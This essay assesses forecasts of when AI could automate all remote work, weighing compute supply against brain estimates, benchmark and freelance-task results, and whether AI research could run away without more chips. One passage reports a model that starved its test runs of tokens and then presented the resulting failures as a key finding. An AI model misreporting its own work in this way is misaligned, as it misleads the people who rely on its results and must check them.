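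Some of the spending OpenAI hoped for may have gone to competitors. Landymore writes that Anthropic dominates sales to businesses, and Forlini reports that Google's latest model was gaining market share. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, raising $81 billion, and by early December its shares were trading 45% above the initial price. Investors evidently expected its sales to keep growing fast, so a plateau at OpenAI doesn't imply a plateau across the industry.

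Chip sales can't stay so far ahead of AI revenue indefinitely. Nvidia was selling chips at a rate of $463 billion a year, more than nine times OpenAI's revenue. Chips last several years and many buyers use them for other services, so the two figures don't have to match. But Forlini also reports that OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. If AI companies can't earn or raise enough to pay for more computing power, Nvidia's growth could stop suddenly, as the growth of internet revenue did after 2000.

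## How much computing power AI workers would need

Erdil's second argument is that even if AI could do every remote job, the world has too few chips to run it at that scale. Erdil expects AI workers at first to use at least as much computing power as the brains of the people they replace. By Erdil's figures, matching all human brains would have taken about 2,000 times the computing power of the chips that existed in late 2024. The shortage has since shrunk faster than Erdil projected, and it was always much smaller for remote workers alone. It could delay automation by some years, but it is a weak reason to expect a wait of two decades.

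### Brains measured in FLOP

Erdil (2024) estimated in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP per second. It has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each fires between 1 and 100 times a second and does roughly one operation per firing. The 2025 article uses the middle value, 10^15, which is about what one H100 chip performs. The world's 8.2 billion brains together therefore perform just under 10^25 FLOP per second, while Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10^21.

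Erdil then looked 20 years ahead. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Suppose the world spends $10 trillion a year on computing, about 9% of its current output:

10^13 × 3 × 10^20 = 3 × 10^33 FLOP a year ≈ 10^26 FLOP per second

This is about 12 times the total for human brains. Erdil took it as a good default date for when AI's work would become more economically important than human work, which isn't quite the same event as the full automation of remote work.

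Erdil didn't calculate when AI's computing power would match that of human brains. Going from 4 × 10^21 to 10^26 in 20 years requires growth of 66% a year. At that rate, the two would be equal around 2040, five years before Erdil's median. Five more years of growth would be almost exactly enough to match brains that do 10^16 operations a second instead of 10^15.

Actual growth has been much faster than 66% a year. At the latest rate from Epoch AI, 2.6-fold a year, the 20 million H100 equivalents of late 2025 would grow to around 50 million by the end of 2026, or 5 × 10^22 FLOP per second. The slower rate would have given about 10^22 from Erdil's starting figure, though that figure covered only Nvidia's chips.

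The comparison also includes children, pensioners and farmers, but Erdil's reasoning is about people who do remote work, and there are far fewer of them. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, cite an estimate of 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. Erdil's figure for worldwide remote-work wages is 2.7 times the American one, which would mean 270 million remote workers worldwide if they all earned American salaries. Most earn less, so the true number is higher, but it is probably below 1.4 billion, or 40% of the world's workers, because remote work accounts for about 40% of wages and usually pays better than other jobs.

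Take a billion as a round figure. These people work about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, whereas chips can run all the time, so matching their brains during working hours takes

10^9 × 10^15 × 40/168 ≈ 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP per second

or about one thirty-fifth of the figure for all of humanity.

| Brains to match | FLOP per second per brain | Date with 66% growth a year from late 2024 | Date with 2.6-fold growth a year from late 2026 |
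|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, all the time | 10^14 | 2035 | 2029 |
| Everyone, all the time | 10^15 | 2040 | 2032 |
| Everyone, all the time | 10^16 | 2044 | 2034 |
| A billion remote workers, in working hours | 10^14 | 2028 | Already passed |
| A billion remote workers, in working hours | 10^15 | 2033 | 2028 |
| A billion remote workers, in working hours | 10^16 | 2037 | 2031 |

A tenfold change in the estimate of a brain's computing power moves the date by four or five years at the slower pace and by two or three years at the faster one. Counting only remote workers has a larger effect than either.

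The table assumes that every chip runs AI workers. In autumn 2025, OpenAI used only about 44% of its compute for inference, according to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*. If the same share applied worldwide, the dates in the last column would be less than a year later. A slowdown in chip production would delay them more, and 2.6-fold growth probably can't last into the 2030s. But even if growth fell to 50% a year immediately, the world would have enough compute for a billion remote workers, at 10^15 each, before the end of 2030.

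### Moravec's paradox as a claim about cost

The calculation assumes that an AI worker needs about as much compute as a human brain. Many people expect it to need far less, because computers that can do a task at all usually do it much faster and more cheaply than people. Erdil's reply starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for people can be hard for computers, and vice versa. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* gives the example of a chess-playing robot, for which finding good moves is easier than moving the pieces.

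Hans Moravec's explanation was that evolution has had much longer to improve our older skills. Erdil added a second condition, that being better at the skill must have helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Abstract reasoning is too recent, and long multiplication was of little use to our ancestors. Since the genome is far too small to store what a brain knows, Erdil concluded that evolution had improved the brain's design and how it learns.

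In the 2025 article, Erdil argued from this that computers have an enormous cost advantage at tasks for which evolution never prepared the brain. The advantage shrinks as AI takes on tasks closer to what brains do well, and it may disappear on the last tasks. For example, Erdil wrote that computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than 10 times faster at the online research done by OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports.

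Erdil saw reasoning models as part of the same trend, along with agents, which reason at length before each action. Both used so much compute that he thought supply, more than demand, was already limiting their use in April 2025. Later evidence supports this view. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) reported in *AgentX* that long, multi-step tasks had come to dominate the work of commercial AI chips by August 2026.

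The three examples are weaker evidence. They compare old abilities with a new one. Computers have done arithmetic for some 80 years, while Deep Research was a few months old. We can't tell whether its advantage was small because online research is close to what brains evolved to do or because engineers had barely begun to make it cheaper. The examples also measure speed rather than computing power, and an agent only ten times faster than a person may still be a hundred times cheaper if one chip runs many agents at once.

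It is also unclear how much remote work resembles what brains evolved for. Erdil's 2024 list of tasks that AI would probably automate early included software engineering, the abstract parts of mathematics and science, writing novels and much of senior management. He expected jobs such as plumbing, surgery and car repair to take longer. Most remote work is much closer to the first group, so Moravec's paradox suggests that AI should need less compute than a brain for a large part of it. Erdil's premise is more plausible for the rest, such as following a long project or making sense of a cluttered screen, where perception and memory matter more.

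A month earlier, Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, had used the figure of 10^15 as an amount that must be sufficient, rather than a minimum, because the brain needs no more than that. A machine with an equally good algorithm would need no more either, and one with a better algorithm could need less. Erdil expected the first human-level AI to have worse algorithms than the brain and to make up for them with more compute. That is a reasonable guess, since AI still needs more examples than people to learn the same thing, but we can't infer from the brain how much extra compute the worse algorithms will take.

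### The advantages of copying

A trained model can be copied without retraining, whereas each person has to learn everything separately. *Counting AGIs* quotes Amodei's claim that the hardware used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that in late 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its compute to run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking at 50 times human speed. By Erdil's measure, that much thinking would take 50 million H100s, roughly all the chips in the world at the end of 2026.

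Sharing one training run among all AI workers explains only a little of this gap. A brain does about as much computing before the age of 30 as in the next 30 years of work, so not having to train each AI worker separately only halves the total. The larger advantage is that a developer can put far more computing into the shared training than any person's education requires, and use the result to make each copy better or reduce the computing it needs to run. Companies could also copy the most productive worker in a field instead of the average one.

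Erdil accepted that these advantages would matter in the long run, perhaps after AI had automated most of the economy. But AI already had them in 2025, and they had not made it unusually productive for the compute it used. The AI industry earned perhaps the low tens of billions of dollars a year, and the world had the equivalent of a few million H100s. Erdil put revenue at about $10,000 a year per H100 equivalent, close to world output per person. He said this figure had not grown since ChatGPT appeared, despite much better models, and might fall by 2030.

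Newer figures make it possible to repeat the calculation. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives annualised revenue of $65 billion for Anthropic, $40 billion for OpenAI and about $11 billion for six Chinese companies. The world probably had about 40 million H100 equivalents by then.

| Revenue counted | Chips counted | Revenue a year per H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Whole AI industry in early 2025, by Erdil's estimate | All | About $10,000 |
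| Eight AI companies in autumn 2026, $116 billion | All, about 40 million | $2,900 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026, $105 billion | The 20 to 30% that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used in 2025, or 8 to 12 million | $9,000–13,000 |

The second row is low because it includes the chips of companies such as Google and Meta but leaves out what they earn from AI. Erdil's figure was probably too high, since Epoch's later counts imply nearly 7 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2025. With revenue of $20 billion to $30 billion, that gives $3,000 to $4,500 per H100 equivalent. However we count, revenue per chip has not risen anywhere near tenfold, as Erdil predicted.

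But revenue per chip is a poor measure of AI's productivity. An H100 costs $7,500 to $10,000 a year when its price is spread over four years, which is about the same as Erdil's figure. Competition should keep revenue near that level even if each chip does the work of many people. Anthropic's accounts show a fairly narrow margin. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the company's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of close to $40 billion, about 60% of its annualised revenue.

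The low revenue is more informative when chips are scarce. If one H100 could fully replace an employee paid $50,000 a year, companies would bid up its rental price towards $50,000 a year until chip production caught up. Rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026, not fivefold. This suggests that AI still can't do most such jobs on its own, but it doesn't suggest that AI will need as much compute as a human brain once it can. Erdil himself warned in the March essay against judging future AI by what current AI can do.

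### How many agents the chips could run

Epoch has twice estimated the size of an AI workforce from how models run, without assuming anything about brains. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from autumn 2025, starts with the 480,000 H100 equivalents OpenAI probably used for inference. Epoch estimated this hardware could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day running GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model.

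Epoch then converted tokens into workers in two ways. One used the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and gave 80 million workers. The other used the number of tokens GPT-5 typically needed for a software task that took a person an hour, 100,000 to 1 million, and gave 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining them gave a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing the same compute by 10^15 FLOP per second per brain gives about 100,000 workers. GPT-5 therefore seemed to need around 70 times less compute than a brain for work it could do. Epoch gives the difference as 500-fold, which doesn't match its own figures.

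That comparison favours AI, because it covers only tasks GPT-5 could already do. The October 2026 estimate uses newer models in long working sessions. Li and Bye projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, and worked out how many chips factories could make from 2025 to the end of 2027. They then multiplied that by the number of agents each chip could run at once, which gave 30 to 170 million agents with the most capable models, or 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model.

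Running day and night, the first group would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time remote workers. The DeepSeek agents would match 8 billion.

If compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the chips sold from 2025 to 2027 will equal about 130 million H100s. Each top agent would then use between 0.75 and 4 H100s, which is close to Erdil's figure of one H100 per brain. Each DeepSeek agent would use about a fifteenth of an H100. These estimates are rough, and agents often work faster than people, so an hour of an agent's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's. But they support Erdil's premise more than the GPT-5 estimate did, and the best agents of 2026 may well use as much computing power as a brain while they work.

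An agent can be running without getting much done. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of the delays in work sessions with Anthropic's Claude came from agents waiting for people. A waiting agent uses little compute, so its chips could run other agents. But as long as agents need this much supervision, the supply of supervisors, as well as the supply of chips, limits how much work they can do.

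The chips may also be able to run more agents than there is demand for. Li and Bye calculated that at current prices, and with only a fifth of the compute serving customers, the agents would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If AI companies' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, it would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Divided among 130 million H100 equivalents, Li and Bye's figure comes to $20,000 to $40,000 per chip, while the $1 trillion comes to about $8,000, which is again close to Erdil's $10,000. A reader of the article objected that prices were halving every quarter, so current prices shouldn't be expected to last.

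Operations per second may also be the wrong unit for these comparisons. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) argues for also counting memory and communication between chips. This broader measure gives 4.6-fold yearly growth. At that rate, capacity for running agents would grow as much in about three and a half years as raw operations would in five or six, and the dates in the first table would come sooner.

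### The price of old abilities and new ones

Epoch's evidence on prices seems to contradict Erdil even more directly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on the science test GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

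The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. Some of the early fall may therefore come from shrinking profit margins rather than from using less compute. One commenter also pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss.

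These figures all describe the cost of a fixed level of ability, but the cost of the newest abilities has not followed the same trend. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that a given test score became 5 to 10 times cheaper to reach each year, but that much of the recent progress had come only from using more expensive models. An earlier version of the study found that the total cost of running the tests had stayed flat or risen, because developers spent the savings on having models do more reasoning.

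Erdil's argument depends only on the cost of new abilities. The last remote jobs that AI learns will require abilities that are new at the time, so doing them could be expensive even while older abilities become almost free. A 13-fold annual fall in the price of answering science questions doesn't refute that. The 2026 agent estimates are consistent with it, because the most capable models supported only a tenth to a sixtieth as many agents as DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same chips.

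But the cost of an ability falls after AI first achieves it. Suppose the first AI able to do every remote job needs so much compute that the world can afford only 1% of the AI workers needed to replace everyone. If the cost then falls 13-fold a year, the shortage ends in less than two years, even if spending never rises. At 4.7-fold a year, it ends in three. For the shortage to last a decade, the cost would have to fall by only about 37% a year, far more slowly than in any of these studies.

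The main uncertainty is whether tests are a good guide to jobs. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article noted that real work also involves failed attempts, checking and human approval, and expected the price of a finished, checked task to fall much more slowly. Tests of science and chess don't measure any of this. If checking accounts for most of the cost of automated work, cheaper computing will help less, and the delay will depend on how soon AI becomes reliable enough to work unsupervised.

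## Whether AI can do broad, messy jobs

Cheap computing doesn't help if AI can't do the work. Erdil also argues that remote jobs demand skills that benchmarks barely measure. Tests up to late 2026 support this, because the best models still failed most office tasks that they had to complete from start to finish. But they were improving fast enough to suggest that they could learn to do such work within years rather than decades.

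### The skills that benchmarks leave out

A benchmark question usually contains everything needed to answer it, and a computer can often grade the answer, but work is rarely like that. Someone organising a conference has to remember what a speaker asked for a month ago, find the right version of the budget, see from the floor plan that the room is too small, and start again when a sponsor withdraws. This requires keeping track of a large body of information (long context), working with a computer screen, images and other tools, carrying out plans that last weeks, and learning on the job.

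In his April 2025 article, Erdil wrote that real workplaces are messy and full of details that people overlook when they think of a job as writing code and reasoning about results. In a later comment on Habryka's 2023 dialogue, he wrote that AI had moved faster than expected overall, but that long-context coherence, agency and "executive function" were only about on trend.

Barnett was more hopeful. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he saw weak agency as a bug developers could fix, perhaps with large-scale reinforcement learning or many records of people making and carrying out plans. Erdil replied that the next increase in compute might fix something else, such as long context, but not agency.

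### What evolution predicts

Erdil expected these skills to be hard for AI based on a comparison with the brain. The December 2024 essay on Moravec's paradox attributed differences in performance to compute, data and algorithms. Leading AI systems already had at least as much compute as a brain and far more data, so Erdil inferred that people must have better algorithms for the tasks they still did better. The evolutionary reasoning behind Erdil's cost estimates implies that those algorithms should be best for old skills that helped our ancestors survive, such as seeing and moving.

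Erdil also suggested a way to recognise such skills. Evolution leaves little variation in abilities it has selected for over a long time, so the best performers should be only slightly better than the median person with equal training. Almost everyone can recognise a cat in a photograph, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. A wide gap between the best and the median is therefore a sign that AI will learn the skill early. One reader objected that hardly anyone could become an Olympic gymnast with any amount of training. Another replied that evolution had selected for walking and running, not gymnastics. The reply is reasonable, but it also shows how easily a defender of the theory can reclassify an apparent counterexample.

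The theory predicts the order in which AI will gain abilities, so AI that could reliably run a stranger's desktop but not prove theorems would be strong evidence against it. Progress so far has roughly matched the prediction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, while agents in early 2026 struggled to copy an article from one website to another.

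The theory predicts the order in which AI will learn skills, but not when it will learn them. It also explains AI's trouble with screens and images better than its trouble with long plans, because Erdil's own list of work that AI would learn early included much of senior management, which depends on long plans. Erdil named a severe shortage of data as the obstacle there, and companies such as Mechanize exist to supply that data.

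In March 2025, Erdil argued that trends are a good guide to tasks AI can already do passably and a poor guide to tasks it can't do at all. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do mentioned neither programming nor mathematics nor image generation. For tasks still out of reach, Erdil preferred to reason from the brain, which proves that a suitable learning algorithm exists. Evolution can't have used more than about 10^45 FLOP to find it. AI developers had probably used between 10^26 and 10^30 in total, and Erdil expected that total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. If every remaining order of magnitude is equally likely to be the one that succeeds, the chance of success by 2030 is

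3 / (45 − 30) = 20%

Erdil halved this to allow for errors in the model, but said the true chance was significantly higher than 10% because extra compute can make up for worse algorithms. The assumption of equal likelihood mostly reflects not knowing which possibilities are more likely. The useful part of the essay is its warning against extrapolating from benchmark scores. Erdil wrote that a benchmark of remote work would show very low scores, and that a straight line through them might reach 100% only after decades or centuries, but that nobody should forecast that way.

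### Epoch's attempts to automate its own work

In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to get AI agents to do three tasks from his job, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. One was to rebuild the website for GATE, which has more than forty parameters. None of the results was good enough to use (Epoch AI, *How close is AI to taking my job?*, 2026).

| Task | What the AI produced | Ho's chance of success by the end of 2026 | Ho's date for even odds |
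|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the GATE website | A working page with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied data | A readable article with too many small errors to be worth fixing | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | The main text on one site, with invented footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

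For the article, Ho gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 about forty comments over two rounds, as colleagues would for a human writer. The model fixed some problems and introduced others. The copying job is dull and takes Ho about two hours. Claude couldn't select the whole text, so it read it from screenshots. OpenAI's agent did better, but its cursor once hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled version to more than ten thousand subscribers.

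Ho finds writing an article easier than building the website, but expects AI to take longer to learn to write one. He also noted that AI's time horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than the headline figures from METR, which tests AI models, but that both were doubling about twice a year. The gap is five to seven doublings, so if the two rates stay equal, AI's work on screens is only about three years behind its work on software. That supports the order Erdil predicted, but not a wait of two decades.

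Epoch ran a larger follow-up test in October. According to Stewart, six models attempted 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and experiment design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee, and one attempt without human help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result. The models were best at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Most of what they missed required judgement or picking up an unwritten pattern from examples. They could propose promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

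In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A person can fix such a mistake in minutes, but has to check the whole experiment to find it. In a graphic design task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style.

The models may have met the easier standards first, so the 65% doesn't mean that they were two-thirds of the way to replacing Epoch's staff. The average can also hide progress. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI does well, the score could stay low while AI takes over more of the work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*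 (Hong, 2026), a follow-up that included newer models, found that none of the six tested met the standard for employees.

### Thousands of tasks in text

Eleven tasks from one research institute can't represent the economy. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech tested language models on 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. People with experience of the work gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings on a nine-point scale, where 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits, 8 that it was as good as an average worker's, and 9 that it was better.

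Across all 41 models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 50% at least 8, and 27% scored 9. The best models of spring 2024 produced acceptable answers to about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By autumn 2025, the share had risen above 70%. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88 to 97% by 2030, depending on task length, or 85 to 96% for work of average quality. They consider this a fast scenario because growth in compute may slow.

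The study also found that AI improves like a "rising tide" that lifts performance on all tasks, rather than in "crashing waves" that take it quickly from failure to success on tasks of a certain length. A model that succeeds at 60% of tasks of one length succeeds at about 53% of tasks ten times as long. On the software and research tasks in an earlier METR study, the same increase in length would cut success from 60% to about 34%.

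Success rates ranged from 50% for legal tasks to 69% for the written parts of installation and repair, and newer models did better in almost every field. This breadth counts against Erdil's view, because progress in management or social work should have been much slower if AI had been learning only tasks that computers can grade.

But the study leaves out most of the skills in dispute. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and the instructions limited answers to 700 words. No model had to open a file, use a program or ask a colleague what a request meant. Some of the tasks would take a person days, and fitting them into one prompt and a short answer probably removed much of what made them long. That may be one reason task length mattered so little, although 84% of the answers were under 600 words, so the word limit itself seldom had much effect.

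Reliability was also a problem. According to the team's fitted curve, the best models never reached 80% success on tasks longer than about five minutes during the study. The average failure rate took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve, which is slow for an employer who needs almost every answer to be right.

Larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks, whereas newer models beat older ones by about the same amount on tasks of every length. Mertens and colleagues suggest that models may need extra training to combine the steps of a long task. If so, better training can teach models some of the skills they lack, as Barnett expected.

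### Complete freelance projects

The best available test of complete pieces of paid work is the Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on the website Upwork and include animations, floor plans, jewellery designs and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, half the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. Human experts compare each AI result with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

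When the index appeared in late 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Experts judged 46% of the failures to be poor-quality work and 36% to be incomplete, and some were both. Other failures had corrupt files, or a house whose design changed from one picture to the next.

By June 2026 the best score was still 4.2%. Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI said that agents could do parts of a project but not reliably finish it, and expected no rapid improvement, according to 商傳媒's *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (2026). Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that by July Claude Fable 5 had scored 15.8%. A straight line through the two previous scores would have reached 100% in three or four decades. Erdil had warned against such projections in March 2025, and the July score is a reason for caution about any late date based on what AI currently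 fails to do.

Part of the jump came from better conditions for the agents. The testers raised the computing budget per project from $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and gave each agent up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. They also added a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The scores therefore don't measure progress in the models alone, though a better setup is just as useful to an employer as a better model.

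The index also excludes projects that involve talking with the client, which is one of the messiest parts of freelance work. Epoch AI has not verified the benchmark and marks it "Not enough info" on its *Remote Labor Index* page. Human judges are slow and expensive, but Center for AI Safety found that an automated judge overestimated the success of newer models by a factor of two to three. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge had to open the model in the right program to catch this, and agents are worst at using such programs.

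Models succeeded about as often on the longer of these projects as on the shorter ones. Current models could finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a fast-moving game, which a skilled person can do quickly. Hearing and reacting are evolutionarily old skills, so this fits Erdil's theory well.

### Screens, games and practice

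AI models quickly got better at using computers during 2026. Epoch tests this skill with *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game in which a model must click on the screen and make long chains of decisions. Stewart reports that within six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the highest difficulty, the best model won 20% of games, compared with about 85% for top human players.

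Erdil and Besiroglu both said that AI success at unfamiliar games would change their minds. The sequel to *Slay the Spire* came out in 2026, and GPT-6 Astra won 35% of games at its highest difficulty. This is close to the test Besiroglu proposed, which was a newly released game, but the sequel resembles the original, which the models knew well. OpenAI also reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. By the standard Erdil set in 2025, that should shorten the forecast.

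Office work has proved harder for AI than games. The software company Zapier runs a test of more than 600 tasks in simulated companies, with email, spreadsheets and customer records spread over 47 apps. It scores agents only on the resulting data, not on their own reports of what they did. On personnel tasks the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded 43% of the time, according to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*.

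Employees need to learn from their mistakes, and learning on the job may be the missing skill with the least evidence of progress. Epoch AI had models play the board game *Earthborne Rangers* repeatedly to see whether they improved with practice. Early models hardly improved. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the best models have scored above the median person on average and have occasionally matched top players. But high scores don't show that a model learns from experience, because it may have been good from the start.

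### Why tasks don't add up to a job

Even near-perfect results on separate tasks would not mean that AI could do a job, because small failure rates accumulate. Suppose a project has 20 steps, each of which must succeed for the result to be usable. If AI succeeds at 97% of steps, the top of the MIT projection for 2030, it completes about 54% of projects. At 88%, the bottom of the range, it completes about 8%. These figures assume that failures are independent and that nobody corrects them. Checking the work can raise completion rates a great deal, but it requires someone's labor.

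A job also includes deciding what the tasks are. In most of these tests, a person had already turned a vague need into a written brief and collected the necessary files. Mertens and colleagues warn that supplying this information in a real company may be difficult, costly or subject to regulation. Clients' needs also change. OpenAI's study with Upwork, *Work at the Frontier*, found that freelance clients asked for new combinations of skills as they used more AI.

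Doing one task in a job can also make a worker better at others. An accountant who enters the figures may spot a problem that someone reading only the final report would miss. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, models jobs with groups of tasks related in this way. In the model, automating the first few tasks in a group adds little to output, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds much more, because the firm can then automate the whole group. The economic effects of AI could therefore stay small for years while its abilities grow, and then increase quickly.

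Ho expects the work left for people to keep changing as AI improves. If AI wrote better questions for Epoch's podcast than the staff do, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. People often discover such obstacles only when they reach them, so Ho thinks forecasts that reduce a job to a few known tasks will usually predict automation too early.

This is the best argument for adding time to any date taken from a benchmark, but it doesn't establish how much to add. Ho guesses that AI will be able to do large parts of his job by about 2029 and all of it a "handful" of years later. His work may be easier to automate than other remote jobs, and Erdil's milestone requires AI to do all of them. Even so, a date of 2045 would mean that automating the rest takes about 16 years from 2029, despite AI companies' strong financial incentive to finish it.

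## Whether AI research can accelerate without more hardware

AI could shorten that wait if it learned to do AI research before it could do most other work. Each improvement would then speed up the search for the next one, and AI might soon be able to do the remaining messy jobs too. Many forecasts of short timelines rely on a software-only singularity, a runaway acceleration of this kind that needs little new hardware. Erdil thought it unlikely in April 2025, partly because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Evidence from inside Anthropic now suggests that the company's pace of progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. But Anthropic's supply of chips was also growing, so nobody yet knows how far research could accelerate without more of them.

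### The condition for a runaway

Suppose AI can do everything that human AI researchers do, and a company runs as many copies as its chips allow. If they find an algorithm that halves the computing power each copy needs, the company can run twice as many on the same chips. The larger group then looks for the next improvement, which is harder to find.

With a fixed stock of chips, research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency. The research equation used in GATE then becomes

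growth rate of efficiency = θ × efficiency^(λ − φ)

where λ is the benefit of extra research effort and φ is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than φ, which means that the returns to research, λ/φ, exceed 1. Each doubling of research effort then more than doubles software efficiency before progress falls back to its old pace.

Epoch estimated the returns to research effort at about 1.25, which means that doubling the effort eventually raises efficiency by a factor of 2^1.25, or about 2.4. The same chips can then run 2.4 times as many AI researchers, so the feedback loop strengthens. If the returns were 0.8, efficiency would rise only 1.7-fold and the loop would die out.

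Acceleration can be slow even when returns are above 1. Epoch's estimate is based on a λ of 0.4 and a φ of 0.32. With those values, each doubling of efficiency takes only about 5% less time than the one before, so progress would still be less than twice as fast after a thousandfold improvement as at the start. Much of the speed would have to come from the initial jump in the number of researchers. A hundred times as much research effort would make progress about six times as fast.

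The estimate of 1.25 also rests on the assumption that research needs only researchers' effort. In Epoch AI's 2025 essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett judged a software-only singularity about as likely as not under that assumption, but they thought the assumption was probably wrong.

### Experiments that need chips

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists compute for experiments as one of several possible bottlenecks in AI research. The others include compute for training, compute to run the AI researchers, and human labour for whatever AI can't do. More thinking can partly make up for a shortage of experiments, because careful researchers choose and design their tests better, but a promising idea eventually needs a large test.

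Economists measure this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, enough extra researchers can make up for a fixed supply of experimental compute. If it is below 1, the fixed supply caps research effort, however many researchers there are. The table shows how much research effort rises when the number of researchers grows but experimental compute doesn't, assuming the two start out equally important.

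| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the researchers | 100 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| 0.7 | 2.4 times the effort | 3.7 times | 5 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.7, even unlimited AI researchers increase research effort only fivefold. With λ at 0.4, this speeds up software progress by a factor of 5^0.4, or 1.9. Progress falls back to its original pace once efficiency has risen by a factor of 5^1.25, or about 7.5. A shortage of experiments therefore stops the loop before efficiency rises tenfold, even though the returns to research are 1.25.

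Erdil and Barnett reached the same conclusion using the same elasticity, which economists had estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing. They knew of no good estimate for AI research. Even an elasticity of exactly 1 would not sustain the loop unless researchers' effort mattered much more than experiments. With returns of 1.25, researchers' effort would have to account for more than 80% of the combined contribution.

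*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity at AI companies using data on salaries, staff numbers, compute prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies use much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to salaries, then compute and employees are good substitutes. By this measure the elasticity was 2.58, high enough for runaway acceleration.

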